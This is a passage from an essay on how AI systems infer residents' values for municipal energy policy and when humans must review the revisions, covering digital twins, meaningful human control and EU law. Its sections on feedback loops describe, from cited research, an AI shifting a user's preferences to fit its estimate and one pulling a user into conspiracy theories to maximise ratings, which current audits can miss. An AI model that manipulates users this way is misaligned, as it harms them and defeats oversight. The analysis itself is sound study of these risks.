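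The second premise is better supported. A participant in *Value Faces* was surprised by her high self-direction score with her boss, until she reread the messages and realised how much freedom he gave her. She did the reflecting herself, using material the system supplied. Even a future model might not be able to predict where such reflection would lead. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them, so asking can itself shape what they prefer. If someone has no settled view before she reflects, there is not yet a correct answer for the model to predict.

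That reply also has limits. According to the research Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. This is a good reason to ask people about near ties and unfamiliar issues, but it gives little reason to ask Sjoerd whether *mienskip* has something to do with community, because he is unlikely to be unsure about that.

Greater accuracy doesn't affect the third premise, about legitimacy, just as a perfect forecast of an election would not make the election unnecessary. But legitimacy doesn't require people to take part in every adjustment. Residents can approve a rule that lets software make certain small corrections, as long as they can see the corrections and object to them.

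The conclusion is therefore right but weak, because a system would satisfy it even if the only human involvement were an official clicking "approve" once a year. The argument rules out full automation but doesn't establish which stages need a person.

### The case for automating more

The Dutch consultation on COVID-19 measures produced 59,461 opinions. If a clearer definition changed the label on one in ten, the organisers would have to contact the writers of nearly 6,000 opinions, many of whom would not answer. Those who did might tire of questions about labels and be less willing to answer when the municipality needed to know whether they valued the landscape more than a lower bill.

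Delaying a correction also does harm. Software assigned Sjoerd's wrong label without anyone's approval. If the municipality then requires approval to remove it, the label is harder to remove than it was to assign. People who are ill, busy or uncomfortable with official messages will keep their wrong profiles longest. The harm done by waiting for a human seems to me the best argument for automation.

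Machines are also getting good at detecting such mistakes and proposing repairs. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model extract lasting facts and preferences from real conversations with chatbots. The most common problem among the doubtful results was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. The researchers trained a small model on human judgements to flag unsupported claims, then had the extracting model revise or remove them. In a test on 250 claims, the rate at which people accepted the claims rose from 58% to above 90%.

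The judges were paid annotators, not the people the claims described. Removing claims also raises the acceptance rate without adding knowledge. Still, the result supports automating the first and third stages. The small model caught 93% of the problematic claims, but about four in ten of its flags were false alarms. That proportion is acceptable if flagged claims are checked again, but far too high for deleting them automatically.

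Having a second model approve the first one's proposals would add less safety than it seems to, because models that share a bias can approve the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues asked people and five language models which facts about a user should influence the answer to a given request. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, with an average kappa of 0.597 against 0.426, but agreement between models and people was only 0.300. The five models shared a bias toward rating facts as relevant. They rated 40% to 60% of the facts relevant, while people rated about 20% relevant.

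Software can do part of the diagnosis. It can tell that a word is missing from a classifier's vocabulary or that a link in the value-option matrix was three mentions short of the threshold, but it can't tell from Amber's messages alone whether she changed her mind in May or was misread in April. It also needs help finding problems, since looking for people whose choices and reasons conflict worked no better than picking people at random.

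### Knowing what people value does not settle what to do

Some decisions would remain open even if a machine could complete all five stages without error. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant may have exact information about what Alice wanted then and what she wants now, but it still has to decide which request to follow, and more information about her values will not settle that.

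In Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model, each version of a person has its own reward function, which scores what the AI does. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best according to every version the person could become. Someone then has to choose which version's evaluation counts. Even a complete formal description may not reveal the right choice, because the same numbers can describe either an AI drawing someone into conspiracy theories or an influence that most people would welcome.

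A council faces the same problem on a larger scale. Even if residents rank cost-effectiveness first, the council shouldn't necessarily choose the cheapest wind farm, because the law may protect the site, the neighbours may have rights that a majority can't override, and people who will live there in thirty years weren't surveyed.

The more directly a system acts on a profile, the weaker the case for letting it revise the profile on its own. When a consultation ends in a report, an automated revision doesn't settle the outcome, because the council still decides what to build. But an assistant or a news feed that acts on each revised weight immediately leaves no separate decision for a person to make.

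### How a system can confirm its own mistakes

Such a system also affects the evidence it will use for its next revision. Suppose Tjitske gives cost and independence from suppliers equal weight, but her energy assistant has wrongly inferred a weighting of 80 to 20 in favor of cost. It shows her ten contracts, eight chosen for price and two for independence. If she likes all ten equally and picks one at random each month, she will pick a cheap one 80% of the time. When the assistant counts her choices, they will seem to confirm its estimate, even though she still gives the two equal weight.

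The assistant can avoid this particular error by comparing what she chose with what it showed her. It is harder to correct for her mind actually changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, provide a simple model of how this could happen. Let V be the weight Tjitske gives to cost and M the assistant's estimate of it. Leaving out her friends, her circumstances and chance, which the full model includes, the two change as follows:

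M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + α · (M(t) − V(t))

The assistant moves its estimate toward her at the rate λ, and its influence moves her toward the estimate at the rate α. Here is what happens from V = 0.50 and M = 0.80 when λ is 0.1, and the assistant either has some influence (α = 0.1) or none (α = 0):

| Round | Her weight, with influence | Estimate, with influence | Gap | Estimate, no influence (her weight stays 0.50) | Gap |
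|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

After ten rounds, the assistant that influences Tjitske looks more accurate than the one that leaves her alone, but half of its improvement came from changing her. If asked now, she will honestly say that 0.67 is about right.

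It helps if the assistant learns faster. With λ at 0.3, the two meet at about 0.58 instead of 0.65. If her bills and her experience keep pulling her back toward 0.50, she will eventually return there, but the assistant's influence slows her down. Tomašev and colleagues show that when circumstances change steadily, the gap between a user and the AI's model of her settles at a size that doesn't depend on α, the strength of the AI's influence. With their default settings, the user trails her circumstances by the equivalent of 40 steps of change, compared with 20 if the AI had no influence. The gap between her and the AI is 10 steps in both cases, so an audit that measured only that gap would miss the influence.

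They call one consequence a *trust trap*. In their model, people use an assistant more when it seems to match their values, so they keep relying on a well-matched assistant even after the values they share with it no longer suit their circumstances. They assume the assistant's influence on people rather than measuring it. They also assume that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, which is a big assumption outside a simulation. But AI does influence people in some settings. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

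A system may have an incentive to influence people. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximises the ratings he gives at the time reaches a positive total by the third exposure, so it will always convert him if it plans at least that far ahead. Training the AI on his original preferences prevents this if he starts out uninterested. But if he starts out as a believer and later loses interest on his own, the AI will try to draw him back in.

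Regularly asking Bob again may not help, because once converted he will say he wants to stay as he is. This is the most serious problem for any scheme that treats the person's approval as the final check. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the AI should aim for, and found that each either risked unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful.

Their formal definition of influence compares how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed had it done nothing. Nobody can observe both for Tjitske, but a municipality could give a random group of residents an unpersonalised version and compare the two groups' averages. If the importance given to cost-effectiveness rises only among people with the personalised version, the municipality shouldn't report that residents have come to care more about cost. It should also keep automatic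 updates small, and stop them once a profile has moved a set distance from the last version its owner confirmed without help.

### AI stand-ins for participants

Some developers want to replace the participant's answers as well. A *digital twin* is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer as that person would. It is fast and cheap, and it can answer any number of questions. If twins reliably answered as the people they represent would, a municipality could have Femke's twin approve every revision without asking Femke.

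Early results looked promising. In one study, twins built from two-hour interviews predicted people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers later. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test with new questions. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 studies, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article:

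| Source of the answers | Accuracy (1 = perfect) | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the 500 answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than using only facts such as a person's age, education and politics. The correlation improved but stayed low. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins stereotyped people, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases and behaved too rationally. The researchers calculated that the mean answer of all the twins was only about as precise as the mean answer of ten real people.

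More recent work mostly agrees. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins can reproduce average effects while revealing little about which individuals differ from the average. Shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would not change the average, so a correct average is no evidence that any twin resembles the person it models. Newer models and richer personal information improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that low average error often came from general patterns in how people score, though GPT-4 was a limited exception for certain traits.

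*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) is somewhat more favourable, describing twins as most defensible for recovering broad patterns and individual response profiles when the prompt contains rich, relevant information. But giving the twins the survey's date and information about events at the time barely improved their predictions. This suggests they may be poor at detecting changes of mind, which often follow events.

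A twin could also answer only when it is sure. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), the twin answered for a crowd worker if its confidence exceeded 75% and otherwise passed the question on. It answered 51.1% of the questions, and its answers differed from the worker's by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. This would spare people about half the questions, but an error of one point, which may be harmless in a survey about products, could easily reverse two values that a resident rates 5 and 6.

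None of these studies had twins approve revisions to a person's values. Even with better models, a twin built from Femke's record will tend to approve whatever fits that record, whether or not she has changed her mind since. Twins are more useful for detecting possible changes. When Femke's new answer differs sharply from her twin's prediction, either the twin is inaccurate or something about her has changed, and both possibilities are worth asking her about.

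### Dividing the work by stake and reversibility

Confidence alone is a poor basis for deciding when to ask a person, because it ignores what happens if the machine is wrong. Let p be the probability that a change is wrong and h the harm it would then do. Asking costs people time, c, and leaves the old entry in place for a while, which does harm d. If consequences were all that mattered, the machine should act alone when

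p · h < c + d

Whether a machine should revise a value without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how likely a mistake is. In an invented example, a wrong label does 1 unit of harm to one person, asking one person imposes a burden of 0.2, and the delay does 0.1 of harm. A relabelling with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected harm of 0.1, which is less than the 0.3 from asking, so the machine should go ahead and tell the author. If the machine is 99% sure that a value is redundant, but deleting it wrongly would do the same harm to each of 1,376 participants, the expected harm is 13.8. Asking 50 residents would impose a burden of 10, so the machine should ask before deleting the value, even though it is ten times less likely to be wrong than in the relabelling.

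Being able to undo a change lowers h only if someone would notice the mistake in time. A label is easy to restore until the council has voted. Restoring Tjitske's old weights would not bring back the opinions she held then. Deleting a value is harder to undo than it looks, because people stop being asked about it and the answers they would have given can't be recovered later.

The formula leaves out legitimacy, which can require human approval even when p is zero. It therefore settles only changes to a person's own entries, and the shared parts need a further rule:

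| Change | What the machine may do alone | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel one text on clear evidence | All five stages, with a notice to the author | Nobody in advance; the author can reverse it |
| Change a person's weights because her behaviour has shifted | Notice, suggest causes and propose | The person |
| Retrain the classifier | Notice, diagnose, propose and test on confirmed labels | A responsible official who has seen which labels would change |
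| Add a value to the list | Find texts that fit no existing value and propose a name | Residents, through the process they have agreed on |
| Delete a value, or change the aggregation rule | Show how the results would change | Residents and the council |

Carroll and colleagues offer a useful test for the first row. Under one of their eight definitions, an AI may act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This is too strict as a general rule, because it often permits no action, but it suits small repairs. Sjoerd would agree that *mienskip* is not leadership both before and after any change of mind, whereas Amber in April and Amber in May would disagree about how much weight to give freedom.

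Small automatic repairs can add up to a large change. If cost-effectiveness has 40 more mentions than nature, relabelling 21 of them as nature would reverse the order of the two values, even though each relabelling affects only one person and is easy to undo. The software should therefore compute the group result before and after each batch, and hold the batch for human approval if the order changes. The person who approves it needs to see the 21 texts, because someone who is only asked to confirm will probably say yes.

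## What meaningful human control requires here

An official who approves a batch of relabelled texts without looking at them takes part in the process but doesn't control it. The same problem arose in debates about autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners widely agreed that people should keep *meaningful human control* over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what made control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one that was meant to apply outside the military too.

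Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a philosophical account of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. They extended this account to systems made up of people, software and institutions, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

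A system satisfies *tracking* if its behaviour varies with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. Correct results are not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies by relying on the snow in most of the wolf photos. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a value classifier that infers sustainability wherever the words "solar panels" appear may be right about most residents. But it isn't tracking their reasons, because it also infers sustainability for Femke, who wanted a lower bill.

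A system satisfies *tracing* if at least one person who designs or uses it understands its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The same person has to understand both. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody satisfies the condition. The same problem arises in a municipality if the data scientist knows the classifier misclassifies Frisian text, while the alderman who signs the report believes it classifies Frisian text accurately.

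Reasons also differ in how close they are to the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can track someone's immediate intentions perfectly and still fail to track their plans and values. An energy assistant that obeys Tjitske's every click on a cheap contract could fail in this way, because she cares as much about independence from suppliers as about price.

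The theory requires the relevant reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they must be. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack therefore has meaningful human control, as does an official who splits fairness into two values to push it down the ranking. Because meaningful human control is compatible with such manipulation, a municipality has to add that the relevant reasons include those of the residents whose values it infers.

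The system must also be able to receive those reasons. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that patients, as well as clinicians, need control, and that inviting patients to take part achieves little if nobody takes what they say into account. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that letting users of generative AI participate does not give them meaningful control if the system accepts only the preferences that a model can recognise. A resident whose main concern is missing from the value list therefore lacks meaningful control, no matter how many sliders she can move.

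### Four properties that designers can check

Engineers, designers and philosophers have since translated the two conditions into four properties that are more practical. Each property is a matter of degree. A system that completely lacks even one of them is not under meaningful human control, but having all four doesn't guarantee it.

| Property | What would satisfy it | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|
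| People have defined where the system may morally operate, and it stays within those limits | The municipality publishes a rule that energy profiles serve energy policy only | A political party uses the residents' value groups to target leaflets |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | Residents and the classifier use the same definition of cost-effectiveness, and officials know where the classifier is weak | Residents mean their own bills, while the classifier counts only public spending |
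| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | Whoever answers for the value list has the evidence, the time and the power to change it | A resident must confirm her profile but cannot alter it |
| Each action of the software leads back to people who knew they were responsible | A log links every change in the results to the person who approved it, or to the rule that allowed it and whoever adopted that rule | The town's ranking changes after an update, and nobody can say who decided on the update |

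The first property extends an idea from automated driving, where engineers specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. The property also covers where a system *ought* to operate. Clustering software can sort voters as easily as opinions on wind farms, so a technical specification alone would not rule out the leaflets.

Under the third property, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Giving residents the final say over the aggregation rule would violate this if nobody had shown them how the rule affects the results.

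### A system that supplies its own yardstick

An investigator can check whether an automated car tracks its driver's reasons by comparing the route it took with where the driver wanted to go. This comparison is much harder for value inference, because the system itself produces the account of people's reasons.

Tjitske's profile overstates how much cost matters to her. An auditor who compares the contracts her assistant recommends with that profile still finds perfect agreement, as he would if the assistant had loaded her neighbour's profile by mistake. The audit shows that the assistant acts on its estimate of her values, but not whether the estimate is accurate. A missing value is even harder to detect from inside the system, since a classifier could score perfectly on the five energy values without anyone noticing that fairness had been left out.

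Breaking the circle requires evidence about people's reasons that the system neither produced nor influenced. Some of it can come from the random sample of residents that could test the estimated weights. If these residents say what matters to them in their own words before they see the list, their answers can also reveal values missing from it.

A second check applies the wolf-and-husky lesson directly. Residents write short texts in which either the reason or the topic changes while the other stays the same:

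| Text | What a classifier that tracks reasons should do |
|---|---|
| "I bought solar panels because my bill frightened me." | Return cost-effectiveness |
| "I bought solar panels because of the climate." | Change the label, although the topic is the same |
| "I insulated the attic because my bill frightened me." | Return cost-effectiveness again, although the topic is different |

A classifier that returns "sustainability" for both of the first two texts is responding to the panels. The residents should write the texts themselves, because a model might produce only the kinds of reasons it already recognises.

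Neither check is fully independent once a system has influenced its users, so it helps to have a comparison group that uses an unpersonalised version. Because these checks fail for different reasons, a profile that passes all of them deserves more confidence than one that is only internally consistent.

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) raises the further difficulty that people can be wrong about their own reasons. He separates *motivating reasons*, the beliefs and desires on which someone acts, from *normative reasons*, the facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, and it stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons, because the underlying theory of responsibility depends on them. A drug addict, for example, still acts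 on her desires but has lost the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping.

Suppose Jelle opposes a wind farm because he thinks it will raise his energy bill, when it would actually lower it. A system that reports his opposition has captured his motive, but a council that acts on the report will not serve what he cares about. Anyone can look up the effect on bills, so this part of his profile can be checked against outside facts. But officials may be tempted to use such checks as an excuse to dismiss whatever residents say as a mistake. It is reasonable to let Jelle decide how much his bill matters to him and to use evidence to determine what would happen to it. The municipality should then show him the figures and ask again, without changing his answer for him.

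### Three arrangements that look like control

Sietske might be able to veto her profile but get no explanation of it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a similar case from hiring. Herbert, an executive with the final say, rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited system recommended rejecting her. The system is biased against Black women, but it is a black box and Herbert justifiably trusts it. Kozlovski reports an argument that Herbert isn't blameworthy for the discrimination because he lacked the knowledge that blame requires.

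Sietske is better off than Herbert because she knows her own values and may recognise a wrong profile without any explanation. Her veto can stop the municipality from using it. But she can't tell whether the fault is in a label, in a link between a value and an option, or in the list. She therefore can't get it repaired, and her neighbours keep the same error. She is also likely to miss a mistake that looks plausible. A veto over the aggregation rule would help her even less, because she can't work out how the rule works from knowing her own values.

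Hanneke, who maintains the classifier for a contractor, has the opposite problem. She knows which Frisian answers it misreads, but only the municipality may order a change, and nobody there reads her memos. The municipality can't satisfy tracing by pointing to her expertise, because it would be unfair to blame her for a fault she reported and had no power to fix. Her knowledge has to reach someone with authority. The municipality could let her suspend publication, or require the alderman to answer her warnings in writing before publication. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people who rely on a system must first check, or have someone else check, that it will let them do their duty, and that designers must make such checks possible. If the alderman never asked about Frisian, he can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know.

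In the last arrangement, a panel of residents has approved all 60 changes the software proposed. The record of approvals isn't enough to tell whether every change was good or the panel would have approved anything. Tracking depends on what the panel would do if it had a reason to refuse. The municipality can find out by warning the panel that some proposals will be tests, then adding a few harmful ones and removing them before they take effect. A panel that catches 80% of bad proposals would approve three in a row less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008).

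### Evidence that overseers fail

Many panels might do badly on such a test. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concluded that the vast majority of research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. Human overseers don't provide the protection against errors, bias and inflexibility that policymakers expect. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse by creating a false sense of security and reducing the pressure on vendors and policymakers to answer for harm.

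Closer to value inference, Wu's experiment with swapped choices and the automation bias in the study by Yun and colleagues point the same way.

Residents have evidence about themselves that the system lacks, whereas officials usually check what an algorithm concludes about strangers. This partly answers the objection, but Wu's participants were also judging their own choices, so self-knowledge doesn't guarantee vigilance. A better reply is that a municipality can measure how often oversight fails, as it would measure a classifier's failure rate. If the panel misses most planted errors, the municipality should give it better evidence or fewer cases. If that doesn't help, the municipality should stop counting the panel as a safeguard, and perhaps stop using the system for anything important.

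### Is the concept too vague, or unfair to the people it names?

Lawyers have found meaningful human control vague, and Kozlovski notes that the philosophical theory deliberately leaves open how deeply the responsible person must understand the system. He adds that reasons sometimes fail to favour a single option, a problem that more precise wording would not solve. If Femke's values support two energy contracts equally well, tracking her reasons can't determine which one the assistant should sign. The assistant should then hand the choice back to her, because silently breaking the tie would add a preference she doesn't have.

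Meaningful human control becomes less vague when people apply it to a particular system. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) does this for partially automated driving, combining measurements of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires and drivers' own accounts. A municipality could similarly record how many planted errors people catch and how many justified corrections take effect, and ask residents whether they feel able to change the result. It needs both kinds of measure because people can feel in control of something they can't influence.

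The other worry is that the concept produces scapegoats. When a self-driving Uber killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, a human test driver was in the car, and people disputed whether the driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators were responsible. Kozlovski stresses that designating a safety driver is not enough to achieve tracing. The driver would also need suitable training and a practical chance to intervene. A municipality that answers a complaint with "you confirmed your profile" makes the same mistake if confirming was the only thing the resident could do.

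Veluwenkamp has a more theoretical objection. On some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a system tracks such a reason, that doesn't show whose reason it is or who is responsible. This is a serious problem for a general theory, but a municipality can make it matter less in practice by deciding in advance who is responsible for each part of the framework.

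### What people want and what they can foresee

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* gives the best picture of the control people want. In the study, eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool that drew inferences about them and linked each one to the messages it was based on. They judged 215 inferences. They had picked about half of these themselves, and the tool picked the rest because they were sensitive.

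Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and reacted with more curiosity than distress. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. Accurate inferences weren't always welcome either, and in 23 of 166 such cases, participants saw no use in the system having the information.

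They wanted different remedies for different problems:

- They wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences. One participant wished she could reply, "you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time."
- They wanted to keep some true inferences but restrict who could use them. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools acted on it.
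- They wanted inferences tied to a passing task to expire.

Seeing the original messages helped participants choose a remedy. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Without seeing the source, that person could have said that the inference was wrong, but not why. The study had few participants, who were fairly young and used to AI, and the tool's inferences may differ from ChatGPT's. Still, the three remedies address different complaints, and a delete button resolves only some of those complaints.

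To protect themselves earlier, by watching what they write, people would need to recognize what a model can infer from it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to read four short texts and judge which of eight personal attributes, such as occupation or birthplace, a language model could infer from each. On average, participants identified the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for guessing. Only 8% got all four right.

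The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% for ChatGPT given the same simple instructions. People mostly paraphrased, which was the least successful strategy. For example, one text revealed that the writer was a taxi driver by mentioning that he drove people around, and a participant changed this to say that he gave people rides.

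The texts were synthetic comments by invented strangers, so people may do better with their own messages. The attributes were also not values, but someone who can't foresee that a sentence reveals her job is unlikely to foresee that it will raise her score for tradition. Consent before the inference is therefore not enough, and people also need controls they can use once they see what the system has inferred.

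### Controls that work after the inference

Such controls can fall far short in commercial chatbots. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 people who donated their data. Only 4% followed a detectable request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. About half contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure, and 7% contained data in legally sensitive categories, mostly about health, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unasked. Most memories did reflect what users had written, so the problem was less their accuracy than users' lack of control over what was stored.

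CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation on memory contains the phrase "You're in control" five times. It also reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that chatbots could sometimes bring back memories users had deleted. These findings concern earlier versions of the products, but they show why someone should test whether a control works before describing it as a control.

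For value inference, five controls would cover most of what people asked for:

| Control | What it needs in order to work | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Visible inferences | Each value appears with its definition and the texts and choices behind it | People may accept a plausible mistake |
| Version history | Dated copies of the profile, list, classifier and aggregation rule, with the reason for each change | A long log helps nobody who has no time to read it |
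| Rollback | The ability to restore one part without erasing later corrections to another | It can't reverse a council vote or a change in someone's views |
| Appeal | A reviewer who didn't make the original decision, can change it and must answer before the council votes | Those with the least time will appeal least |
| Limits on use | Named purposes and recipients, an expiry date and technical barriers to other uses | Published results remain public |

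Rollback is difficult because it can erase people's corrections. Suppose the municipality retrains its classifier on 1 June and discovers on 20 June that the new version misreads tenants. If it restores a full backup from May, it also deletes every correction that residents made in those three weeks. It should store residents' own labels separately from the classifier's, restore only the classifier, and then reapply the residents' labels over the classifier's. It should also tell anyone whose profile changes as a result.

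The controls also depend on one another. Femke can't appeal against an inference she can't see, and a reviewer can't tell a correction from a change of mind without earlier versions of her profile. Limits on how the profile is used matter even when the other controls work, because the more accurate it is, the more useful it is to someone who wants to manipulate her.

### What EU law requires

EU residents already have a legal right to some of this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017, in a case brought by the exam candidate Peter Nowak, that this can include opinions and assessments. A value profile attached to Femke's name is therefore her personal data, even though she never supplied it. She can obtain a copy, have inaccurate data corrected and, under certain conditions, have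 data erased or object to its use. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used the right to a copy to obtain their ChatGPT histories.

Stricter rules apply to data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. In 2022 the Court held that these rules also cover data that reveal sensitive facts only through inference. A ranking of someone's values could easily fall under the rules.

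The right to correction covers errors, but probably not changes of mind. In Nowak's case, the Court held that whether data are accurate depends on their purpose. Wrong exam answers are accurate data because they record what the candidate knew at the time. By the same reasoning, Amber could demand that the municipality fix a misreading of her April comments. If she changed her mind in May, she probably could not demand that it rewrite an accurate April profile.

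These rights are weakest where a revision affects the most people. Femke can contest her own labels and weights, but the value list and the aggregation rule are not data about her, and properly anonymised group results fall outside the GDPR. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and entitles people to an explanation of them. An assistant's refusal to give someone an energy contract might count as such a decision, but a consultation that only informs a council usually won't.

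The EU's AI Act comes closer to meaningful human control. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a requirement that resembles the third of the four properties. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

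Even then, the oversight duty may not apply to a consultation like the one in Súdwest-Fryslân. The list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to influence how people vote, but a survey of what residents value in energy policy doesn't clearly fit any category on it. A municipality that wants a competent person to have real authority over its value inference will probably have to impose that requirement on itself.
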